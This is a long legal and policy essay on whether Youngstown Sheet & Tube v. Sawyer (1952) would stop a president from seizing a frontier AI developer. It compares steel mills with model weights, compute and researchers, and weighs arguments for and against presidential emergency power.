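# Presidential Seizure of a Frontier AI Developer: How the Case Differs from the Steel Mills of 1952

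## The 1952 steel seizure and what an AI developer owns

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the United States Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The decision remains the leading case on how far a president may act on his own constitutional authority. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether *Youngstown* would also stop a president from taking over one depends on what the justices decided, about which they agreed less than the vote suggests, and on what such a company has that a government could take.

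In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president give defence orders priority, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The dispute ended with the department designating the company a supply-chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A seizure on presidential authority alone would go much further than a threat made under a statute, and the steel case is the obvious place to start.

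### The seizure of the mills

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers and the steel companies disagreed over a new labour contract. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The board's report did not settle the dispute, and on 4 April 1952 the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. Truman issued Executive Order 10340 on the evening of 8 April, about two hours before the strike was due to begin.

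*Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library) opens with Truman's reasons for seizing the steel mills. He argued that nearly all weapons contained steel, that the Atomic Energy Commission needed it for its programmes, and that a stoppage would put soldiers in combat in greater danger. In his broadcast that night, he said he would be failing his oath if he did not do whatever it took to arm them (Truman Library, 1952). The argument in the AI debate that a president must control the material behind the most advanced weapons therefore dates back at least to Truman, who made it unsuccessfully in 1952.

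Truman's order directed Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of the plants and keep them running. The encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340 (1952)* puts the number of companies at eighty-seven, ranging from United States Steel to a maker of steel barrels. Day-to-day operations changed very little. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his regulations. Managements went on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and could go on paying dividends. Sawyer did gain the power to fix wages and working conditions, the subject of the dispute, and he was to return the plants once the national defence no longer required him to hold them. Truman took possession of the plants but left title with the companies. The union supported him, so the steelworkers stayed on the job.

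Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* notes that he conceded Congress could overrule him. Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them.

Part of Truman's difficulty was what he had left unused. The opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, describe three courses that Congress had already laid down:

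- Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president could seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory defence order.
- Under the Defense Production Act, he could condemn property, which means forcing a sale through the courts.
- Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could seek an injunction holding off a strike for eighty days.

Truman followed none of them. His lawyers dismissed the Defense Production Act's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress's 1947 vote against adding a seizure power to Taft-Hartley hurt his case more.

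### Inherent power and how the justices tested it

Without a statute to rely on, Truman's lawyers turned to inherent power, which is authority that a president claims from the Constitution itself. They looked for it in three phrases of Article II: the clause that vests "the executive Power" in the president, his duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and his title of commander in chief. The Solicitor General, who argued the government's case, read the first as "a grant of all the executive powers of which the Government is capable".

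Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case that prudence had usually kept presidents from testing claims of inherent power in court, and it still does. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case over President Trump's tariffs, the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It relied entirely on a 1977 emergency statute and lost because the Court held that the statute did not authorize the tariffs. A president who seized an AI developer on inherent power alone would be making Truman's argument, which Trump's lawyers declined to make about tariffs.

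Justice Hugo Black, writing the opinion of the Court, held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress authorised Truman's order. The commander in chief's authority did not cover it either, even granting that the "theater of war" is an expanding concept, because keeping labour disputes from stopping production is a job for lawmakers. Nor did the executive power, which Black read as a power to carry out laws. Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy, and authorised an official to make further rules under it, just as a statute does. It directed that "a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President". Black concluded that Truman had made law, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Much the same order would have been ordinary execution of the law if Congress had first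 passed an act telling the Secretary to run the mills during a strike.

Black's reasoning gives little weight to the importance of steel or to precedent. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress, he answered, Congress had not lost its powers as a result. Under this reasoning, showing that an AI model matters more than a steel mill would not help a president's case. The president would have to show that taking the model is not lawmaking.

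Jackson joined Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* but also wrote his own, and his is the one later courts have used. He wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" according to what Congress has done, and he sorted presidential acts into three categories, which he admitted were somewhat over-simplified.

When Congress has authorised a president's action, expressly or by implication, the president has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. One of Jackson's examples was *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case about a ban on arms sales to two warring South American countries. President Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed the ban under a resolution of Congress.

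When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the president and Congress may share authority or it may be unclear who has it. His example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make the government justify his detention before a judge. The Constitution implies that habeas corpus may be suspended in a rebellion but does not specify who may do so. Lincoln suspended it himself, and Congress ratified his decision in 1863. Jackson expected disputes of this kind to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory.

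When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject, and he can win only if a court holds that Congress may not legislate on it. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set three statutory policies for seizing private property and Truman had followed none of them.

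Jackson's other example of this third category was Roosevelt's failed attempt to dismiss a Federal Trade Commissioner whom a statute protected. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent and let the president remove such commissioners at will. The category survives, and *Slaughter* illustrates what a president needs to win in it. The majority held that executive power belongs to the president alone, that it includes the power to remove officers, and that Congress therefore could not restrict the removal of these commissioners. (On the same day the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.) A president who seized an AI developer in defiance of a statute would need an equally strong holding, but about someone else's property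 rather than his own subordinates.

The choice of test matters because the two can give different results. Jackson's result depends on the statutes in force, while Black's rule is the same whatever Congress has done, and the statutes on AI are not the ones Truman faced. Later cases favour Jackson. Justia's annotation cites *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court returned to his analysis, and *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues called his scheme the proper framework. Justia also doubts that Black's opinion lays down a constitutional rule, since four of the six justices in the majority seem to have cared more that Congress had considered and rejected seizure than that Truman had made law.

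Those differences matter for AI because a future president's lawyer could try to defend a seizure without overturning *Youngstown*, by showing that the case falls within the room some of the majority left. Justice Felix Frankfurter relied on the record of what Congress had refused to grant, while Justice William Douglas argued that only the branch able to pay for property may authorise its seizure. Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark left room for presidential action in graver emergencies, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, would have upheld Truman's seizure. The reference entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* counts only Black and Douglas as insisting on specific authority for a seizure. Jackson is harder to place than that count implies. His middle category may allow a seizure without such authority, but he also thought that military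 command gives a president no right, "without support of law", to take people or property because the armed forces need them.

The government's chief precedent was Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in California in June 1941, six months before the country entered the war. Jackson had defended that seizure as Attorney General, but in his opinion in the steel case he denied that it was a precedent. North American was under contract to supply the government, and nobody claimed that the steel companies were. Congress had expressly authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders. North American's owners had all but consented. The plant contained government machinery and materials, and violent pickets were keeping willing workers away from them. These distinctions all concern the dealings between the company, the government and Congress, not how badly the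 country needed aircraft. So the differences an engineer would notice first between a steel mill and an AI company may not be the ones that matter to a judge.

### What a frontier AI developer has

A frontier AI developer's product is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. The model's abilities depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model may have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

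Training sets those numbers. A new language model's weights start out more or less random. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of web pages, books, computer code and other data that the company has gathered, bought or generated. Later rounds of training use example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results to shape the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. These rounds also change the weights, so a government holding the file would have a model with its maker's restrictions partly built in.

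The finished weights are a file. At one byte each, a trillion weights would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A thief or an agency that copies the file leaves the original in place, and the company can go on selling access as before.

Frontier developers do not always own their compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which they train and run their models. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Google DeepMind uses data centres that Google owns, but OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, describes commitments to buy compute that range from billions to tens of billions of dollars.

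Customers send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the model produces responses that are sent back to them. Customers of a closed service never receive the weights. The developer can use records of what people ask, and of which answers they prefer, in the next round of training.

A frontier developer also has training code, the software that defines the model's design and runs the training process, and researchers who know why the code is written as it is. jhallard sees the main difference from a steel mill here. He grants that frontier developers increasingly resemble heavy industry, because they control land, grid capacity, gas turbines and a great deal of machinery, and turn raw material into a product on which other businesses depend. But they have no settled recipe for that product. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, ordinary training runs disappoint,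 and what a handful of people know can determine whether a developer leads or falls in the middle of the field. Those people can leave when they like, because California does not hold employees to non-compete agreements, and many of them are already rich.

This is one insider's essay, and jhallard describes its account of how a coerced company would decay as a thought experiment. Its best evidence is Meta, which hired researchers away from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had still not rejoined the leaders when the essay was written in early 2026. If money, chips and famous names were not enough for Meta, they might not be enough for a federal department either. But one company's bad stretch is weak evidence for a general rule, and the fortunes of AI companies change quickly.

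An AI model also becomes outdated quickly, whereas a mill that Sawyer took over in April would roll the same steel in June. By jhallard's estimate, a model that the government took in April would fall behind the best closed systems within a quarter, and within a year it might trail what capable hobbyists can run at home. Unlike better steel, which does not improve the next batch, a good model helps to build its successor, because most of the daily work at these companies is writing software, which the models can do.

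| | Steel mill, 1952 | Frontier AI developer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Furnaces, rolling mills, stocks of ore and coal | Weights, training code, data, researchers' know-how |
| Location | Fixed industrial sites | Files on servers, often in several data centres; staff in offices |
| Ease of copying | A second mill takes years to build | Weights and code copy in minutes or hours; know-how copies slowly |
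| Dependence on staff | A large workforce, which a union can call out on strike | A small number of researchers with rare skills, each free to resign |
| Owner of the physical plant | Usually the steel company | Often a cloud or data-centre company; sometimes the developer or its parent |

Steel mills also depended on their workers, which is why the threat of a strike moved Truman to act. He could keep the mills running by seizing them over the owners' objections because the workers supported him. A president might not have the same support from AI researchers, some of whom chose their employers on grounds of conscience.

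A president who seized an AI developer might not want what Truman wanted, which was for the mills to keep making the same products for the same customers. In jhallard's scenario, the government first demands access to a model, then a say in how it behaves, and finally control of the company. A president might also want to keep a model away from foreign rivals or stop its development. A copy of one file would be enough for some of these purposes. Others would require the data centres, which may belong to a company that isn't involved in the dispute, and the continued work of people, whom an order to take possession of "plants, facilities, and other property" would not cover.

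It is unclear which differences between a steel mill and an AI developer matter in law, and whom they favour. Some may have no legal effect. Others could support either side. For example, if a spy can copy a file in an afternoon, that seems as much a reason for a judge to step in before the government makes its own copy as for a president to act quickly.

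## The case that frontier AI gives the president a stronger claim

People who think a president would have a stronger claim to an AI developer than Truman had to the steel mills mainly cite the danger AI poses. Losing steel production would have weakened the country in a war, but they argue that a sufficiently capable AI model could threaten the government itself. Thomas Geoghegan, a labour lawyer, made the constitutional argument in *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in May 2023. In a few lines on *Youngstown*, he wrote that the steel industry was making steel, "not developing a potential threat to the existence of ...".

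That March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoghegan argued that the profit motive makes it impossible for the companies to stop, so the signatories should have appealed instead to officials who have sworn to uphold the Constitution, just as Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb. He cited an estimate in *The Economist* of a 5 per cent chance that AI exterminates humanity, and pointed out that nobody would let airliners fly if they crashed at anything near that rate.

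Geoghegan's argument rests on more than the size of the risk. His worst case is a privately developed system with "an independent capacity, under private control, to declare and wage war". The Constitution gives those powers to the government. If a company acquired them, a president who stepped in could claim to be defending the constitutional order rather than setting industrial policy, and Black's complaint that Truman had made law would lose some of its force. But the power to declare war belongs to Congress, so the company would be encroaching on Congress first, and it isn't obvious why the president should respond on Congress's behalf without asking.

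### Running the company or holding it still

A president could claim either full or limited power over a frontier AI company. Under the full claim, he may take the company and run it, deciding what its researchers build and who may use it. Under the limited claim, he may inspect the company, secure its models against theft, or halt its work while Congress decides what to do. Geoghegan defends only the limited claim, although talk of a threat to the state's existence sounds like an argument for the full one.

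Geoghegan would have the president issue an executive order putting independent directors, paid by the government, on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document on AI development and would have some say in keeping projects consistent with national security. They would also report regularly on the risks to the president, who would pass their reports to Congress. The order would lapse after a year unless the directors had found security concerns that justified renewing it, and Congress could override it at any time. Until Congress did so, Geoghegan argues, the president would be using an "inherent emergency power".

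Geoghegan calls his plan "a form of nationalization" but denies that it is the "outright nationalization" that the Court stopped in 1952. The denial is mostly fair, since directors without a vote would not run the companies. But his reason, that the companies would stay in private hands, does not distinguish his plan from Truman's, which also left title with the steel companies. A better distinction is that Sawyer could set wages and give orders, whereas Geoghegan's directors would mainly read and report.

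He describes that work as intelligence collection, so that the Fifth Amendment's requirement to pay for property the government takes would not apply. He does not address whether compulsory inspection of a company's files would comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. He also wants to curb a company's ability to build a "godlike" AI, but non-voting directors could not do that. The president would need a further order to stop work.

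Geoghegan also relies on the Defense Production Act, which he says lets a president requisition any product that may have a military use. If he is right, the president has authority from Congress and does not need inherent power. But a president who skips any procedures Congress attached to that authority is in the same position as Truman.

The last example is Abraham Lincoln, who defied Chief Justice Roger Taney's 1861 ruling that he could not suspend habeas corpus without Congress. Geoghegan concludes that, in a true emergency, a president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him. This is advice for a president who has already lost in court, so it gives a judge no reason to find his order lawful. It also weakens the limited claim, which is attractive largely because other branches keep the last word. And Lincoln could at least cite the habeas corpus clause, which, as Jackson observed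 in the steel case, is the Constitution's only express provision for extraordinary power in a crisis.

### Vinson's dissent

The best judicial support for the limited claim is the dissent in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Chief Justice Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the evidence of an emergency overwhelming. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, had sworn that 84 per cent of the country's output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods. Another 35 per cent of a different form of steel was going into ammunition, and four-fifths of that ammunition went to Korea. The country had no appreciable stocks. The steel companies filed nothing to contradict Lovett.

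Vinson argued that a president who sees a disaster coming, for which Congress has made no specific provision, may keep things as they are until Congress can act. Congress had ordered a military build-up and the control of inflation. A strike would have damaged the first and meeting the companies' price demands would have damaged the second, so Truman temporarily seized the mills to protect both. Vinson compared this to a judicial stay, which keeps a situation unchanged so that there is still something to decide when the court rules. He did not consider the seizure dictatorial, because Truman had reported it to Congress at once and left the final decision to Congress. He accused the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which a president facing a catastrophe could only send Congress a recommendation and wait.

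The president's precedents vary in strength. In 1909 President William Howard Taft learned that private parties were acquiring public oil land so fast that none would be left within months. Although a statute had opened the land to buyers, Taft withdrew it from sale to give Congress time to legislate, and the Supreme Court upheld him in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). Halting the release of an AI model while Congress debates would be similar in purpose, except that the government owned the oil land.

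As precedent for seizing private property, Vinson cited Lincoln's seizure of the railway and telegraph lines leading to Washington, which Congress confirmed many months later. He also cited *United States v. Russell* (1872), which concerned three river steamers that army quartermasters took during the Civil War. The Court said in *Russell* that immediate public danger can justify taking property without the owner's consent if the government proves the emergency and pays. Justice Douglas, who voted with the majority in the steel case, treated such wartime seizures as a separate category because they were part of military operations.

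Vinson feared that Congress would have nothing left to act upon, a concern that applies more strongly to AI than to steel. Steel mills can restart after a strike, even if soldiers short of ammunition cannot wait for them. But Congress cannot recall model weights once a thief, or the company itself, has spread them around the world. A short freeze would therefore preserve Congress's options more clearly than Truman's seizure did.

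Other parts of Vinson's dissent fit an AI seizure less well. Vinson insisted that Truman was carrying out programmes that Congress had enacted and was not acting solely on "his own notions of the public welfare". A president who halted a training run would have to name the programmes he was saving. Vinson also stressed that the whole country's basic steel production was about to stop, and he set aside the case of "even a single industrial plant". A president who seized one AI developer while its rivals went on selling similar models would have to explain why that developer was different.

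The seizure Vinson would have upheld also went further than Geoghegan's directors, since it put a cabinet secretary in charge of the companies. Vinson's dissent therefore supports a temporary version of the full claim, but it gives little support to a president who intends to keep an AI developer or change what it makes.

A dissent is not binding, but Clark and Burton, who were in the majority, left room for graver emergencies. Clark wrote that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, and that such a grant "may well be necessary to the very existence of the Constitution itself". Congress had prescribed procedures for the crisis Truman faced, but Clark thought that where it had not done so, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Burton said the strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and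 left open what a president might do in either case.

Counting the three dissenters, five of the nine justices either accepted some such power or declined to rule it out. Their opinions disagree, so the votes do not add up to a holding, and Burton did not commit himself to recognizing the power. Still, Clark, who voted with the majority, used language about the existence of the Constitution that is close to Geoghegan's about the existence of the state.

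### The argument in steps

Assembled from Geoghegan, Vinson and Clark, the argument for the limited claim runs as follows:

1. The president has some constitutional power to meet a grave emergency for which Congress has made no provision. (Legal)
2. The graver the emergency, the greater the power, and nothing is graver than a threat to the existence of the state. (Legal)
3. A particular developer has, or will soon have, a model that poses such a threat. (Factual)
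4. The harm could come before Congress is able to legislate, and nobody could reverse it afterwards. (Factual)
5. Congress has not prescribed some other way of dealing with the danger. (Legal, since it depends on how one reads the statutes)
6. Inspecting the developer, securing its models or halting its work would reduce the danger, and nothing milder would do. (Factual)
7. A temporary measure that the president reports at once, and that Congress can end, protects Congress's power instead of usurping it. (Legal)
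8. Therefore the president may inspect, secure or halt until Congress decides. (Conclusion)

The full claim also needs a factual premise, that only running the company would avert the danger, and a legal one, that emergency power lets the president run a business for as long as the president sees fit. Neither Vinson nor Clark held that emergency power extends that far.

Truman's lawyers supported their factual premises with sworn figures that the other side did not challenge. Geoghegan had weaker evidence for his, an estimate of 5 per cent with no date, and he allowed that godlike AI might be years away. If it is, Congress has time to pass a law, and his premise that the harm could come first fails. His proposal suits this uncertainty better than his rhetoric does, because he wants people inside the companies who can find out when to call a pause. Uncertainty about how near a danger is gives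 the government a decent reason to inspect a company, a weaker reason to stop its work, and a poor reason to take it over.

The evidence has grown since 2023, and some of it comes from the developers. In 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected companies and organisations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that a developer that does this has conceded the central premise behind state control, which is that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

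A government lawyer could put such statements before a judge, and the company would find them hard to disown. But they are opinions, whereas Lovett had production figures, and a 10 per cent chance over ten years falls short of the imminent attack Burton described.

### Who expects nationalisation and who thinks it lawful

Several executives speculated about nationalisation in early 2026. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said technology companies that expect to take everyone's white-collar jobs but refuse to help the military will bring nationalisation on themselves. Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, replied "Good point". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path.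 In the remarks Futurism reported, none of the three said that a president could lawfully nationalise a company alone.

The Cairo Review essay is also a forecast, but a more careful one. It describes government involvement escalating from mandatory reporting and testing, to permission for some releases, and then to classified work and priority access to computing. A hard takeover would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed the government or a crisis intervened, and it would raise constitutional questions that nobody could resolve quickly. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, and the essay treats the dispute over the model as perhaps the first real test of this system. The restriction was similar in substance to the halt that the limited claim describes, though its legal basis may have differed.

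Other people want public ownership, which is different from saying that a president may impose it. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, but that reasoning would support an act of Congress as much as an executive order. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed such an act. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that even this plan would violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation.

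President Trump said in June 2026 that his officials would look into "a partnership with the American public". Dolan's *Automatic for the people* (2026) explains that the talks behind that remark were about companies giving up shares voluntarily. But when asked in September whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered "I hope not", as reported in BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

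The full claim therefore has hardly any defenders in print, and the administration's conduct does not support it. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) counts forty companies in which Washington owned stakes by November 2026. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts these deals with Truman's seizure, because the administration had so far taken its stakes with the companies' consent. The administration has also cited statutes for the deals. None of those statutes expressly authorises the government to own shares, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*, and officials have admitted several times that they lack the power and have asked Congress for it.

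## The case that an AI developer is protected as the steel mills were

People who think *Youngstown* would protect an AI developer can start from Black's rule, which depends on who made the order and not on what property it covers. Under that rule, a president may not take a business, whether it rolls steel or trains models, unless Congress or the Constitution lets him. Nor can a president argue that the Court was considering only physical plant, because Sawyer's order taking the mills, reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), also covered "franchises, rights, funds and other assets" used in running them.

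Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still hold this position. Black wrote that Congress's power to adopt Truman's policy was "beyond question", and Jackson supposed nobody would doubt that Congress could take over the supply of war goods as a government enterprise. An opponent of presidential seizure can even want the government to own every frontier developer, as long as Congress makes that decision.

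Supporters of a presidential power can reply that fewer justices shared Black's reasoning than the label "opinion of the Court" implies. Even Frankfurter, who joined the opinion, thought the separation of powers was "more complicated and flexible" than Black had made it look. Supporters can add that an order to lock up one file looks less like a statute than Truman's order, which let a cabinet secretary set wages across an industry. That argument would help a president who wants to secure a model for a few weeks, but it would do little for one who wants to run the developer. Running it would require the president to make rules about who may use its models and for what, and Black objected to presidents making rules.

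### What the government swore about steel

In affidavits in the Supreme Court record, Truman's officials said the country could not fight or build nuclear weapons without steel. Geoghegan's contrast between AI and an industry that was merely "making steel" understates how important they said steel was.

Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore that a prolonged stoppage "would be catastrophic". Military goods were taking 13.5 per cent of the country's carbon steel, about a third of its alloy and stainless steel, and most of its superalloy steel. Jet engines required high-alloy steel. The army had also chosen to use more shells so that it would lose fewer men. An infantry division had 50 per cent more firepower than in the Second World War, and for some weapons the army had raised the rate at which each gun could use ammunition by 60 per cent. A shortage of steel would therefore mean more soldiers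 killed. Lovett added that national security prevented him from publishing the full breakdown.

Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the argument closest to the modern one. His agency was building plants in South Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio to make material for atomic weapons. The plants needed nearly every kind of steel and had unusually little in stock. Dean swore that a long stoppage would cause delays the builders could never make up, and that the commission would then be unable to raise weapons production to the level the president had set.

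Henry Fowler, who ran the agency that allocated scarce materials, estimated that the strike would cut supplies of iron and steel by about 90 per cent. He said that one week without steel could set back production of engines and turbines by a month, and that eight weeks would paralyse the manufacture of nearly all weapons containing it. Manly Fleischmann, the Defense Production Administrator, swore that no other source could replace the lost steel. Oscar Chapman, the Secretary of the Interior, described how the shortage would affect oil wells, gas pipelines, power stations and coal mines.

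The justices had all this evidence before them, in wartime, and six of them ruled against Truman. Black repeated the government's claim that it was averting a national catastrophe, then asked where the president's authority came from. Anyone who argues that AI is different because national survival depends on it has to explain why similar evidence about steel, including its use in the atomic programme, did not lead the Court to uphold the seizure.

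Supporters of a seizure can point out that Burton and Clark ruled against Truman because Congress had laid down other procedures, whatever the importance of steel. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which a naval officer, on the president's instructions, seized a ship coming from a French port. Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships sailing to one, and the Court held the instructions unlawful. On this reading, evidence like Dean's could carry more weight where Congress has prescribed no procedure. Supporters can also argue that Truman's officials feared a shortage, whereas an AI model's existence may itself be the danger. The first argument is stronger because it rests on the reasoning of two justices in the majority, but it makes a president's case depend on what Congress has enacted about AI.

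### Jackson's warning

Jackson's further objection does not depend on the statutes. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote in the Supreme Court's steel case, and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His example was Weimar Germany, whose constitution let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement when public order was seriously disturbed. Governments of every political persuasion used the power on more than 250 occasions in thirteen years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights altogether, and nobody restored them. In France and Britain, by contrast, parliament granted emergency powers and could end them. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls their use.

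Justice Jackson thought the United States already had a safe way to expand presidential power in an emergency. Congress passes laws granting the powers in advance, and a president can use them only after proclaiming an emergency. In 1939 the Attorney General counted ninety-nine such laws.

Truman's lawyers also argued that because he had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the steel the troops needed. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming", because it would let a president create the need for his own powers. A president could do the same with AI by urging American companies to develop it faster than China and then citing that race as the emergency that lets him seize one of them.

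In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) warns that an AI arms race could become a permanent emergency. He argues that courts usually defer to presidents who plead national security, and that *Youngstown* is one of a few famous exceptions. In practice, emergency power has been limited because wars and crises ended. AI could remove that limit by giving adversaries a constant supply of cheap attacks. In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, and within hours the president invokes two statutes and inherent power to monitor networks and payments. The monitoring continues after the attack ends two days later.

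Supporters can answer that Truman's conduct was nothing like what happened in Weimar, since he promised to accept Congress's decision, and the limited claim would require the same of a president who halted an AI developer. But the promise would not prevent a president from vetoing a bill that restricts his powers, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a majority large enough to override him. If so, Congress's power to end the seizure would be much weaker than Vinson supposed.

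A better answer for the supporters is that Congress may be unable to legislate on AI quickly. That would weaken part of Jackson's argument, which was that the president needed no inherent emergency power because Congress could grant large powers with "ease, expedition and safety". Jackson saw this difficulty and wrote that only Congress could keep power from slipping through its fingers. He still thought courts should be the last to give up government by law, so a slow Congress would not have persuaded him to uphold the seizure.

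### What a president would gain

By seizing the steel mills, Truman gained the power to keep them running and to set their workers' terms of employment. A frontier AI developer could give a president a means of watching people and enforcing rules against them, which no steel mill could.

Rozenshtein describes how a president could use AI to extend his power. Legislatures write more laws than officials can enforce, and they set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors will leave minor cases alone. An AI system could identify every person who overstays a visa and start proceedings against all of them. A president could also use AI to flood the public with personalised messages, or to check the work of nearly three million federal employees against his known preferences. The Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, had already used Meta's Llama 2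 model to sort employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Meta could not refuse, because it had released the model's weights for others to use.

The Llama example suggests what a seizure would add, though Rozenshtein was not discussing the seizure of a developer. A company that keeps its weights to itself can refuse the government. In the dispute of February 2026, Anthropic was prepared to lose a $200 million contract over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*. After the company refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* recounts. Anthropic could still withhold its consent even if the government took away its business, but a seizure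 would have ended its ability to do so.

The opposing side's most distinctive argument is that the more powerful the technology is, the worse it is to let one official take it without anyone's agreement. It is distinctive because it uses the supporters' main premise against them. One reply is that a president might not need to seize anything. Rozenshtein thinks the government could do most of what he fears with tools available in 2025, and a president might get those from open models or a more willing supplier. This reply is weaker if the best closed models are well ahead of the open ones. Another reply is that leaving a very powerful system with its owners leaves it with people nobody elected. That is a good reason for public control, but Congress could provide that too.

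A judge might also decline to consider what a president could do with the company later. Such predictions have no obvious place in Black's reasoning, but they do in Jackson's, since he asked what would follow if the Court endorsed the power.

### Authority from Congress and control without seizure

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours two controls milder than seizure: a licence that a developer would need before training or releasing a model, and a scheme for classifying dangerous research. It concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could impose even these. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance. The paper's model for secrecy, the Atomic Energy Act, is itself a statute.

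If a licence needs an act of Congress, a seizure plausibly does too, but this does not follow automatically. The major questions doctrine is a way of reading statutes, and a president who relies on inherent power cites no statute. Supporters of a seizure can also cite Mark and Scher, who observe that governments have usually regulated new technologies after a catastrophe and warn that with AI this may be too late. But they want Congress to act sooner and do not propose that a president act without it.

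Other opponents think seizure is unnecessary. A government can gain much control over a company without owning it, through contracts, purchasing decisions, security rules, inspectors, export controls and seats on the board. Writers on AI policy call the gradual build-up of these measures soft nationalization. The emergency argument requires a president to show that nothing short of seizure would meet the danger, and that is hard to show if soft nationalization works.

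Buntz reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 invited companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and that a second directive that week promoted the military use of commercial AI. Trump seemed to think such measures were enough. The Russian news agency TASS's *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ* reports that, when asked in June about using the Defense Production Act on AI developers, he said he would consider it but was not sure he would have to, because the industry was behaving responsibly.

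The argument's obvious weakness is that much of this control depends on the companies' cooperation. The June review was voluntary, so a developer that had built something dangerous might decline it. Trump had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day window after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks called to object.

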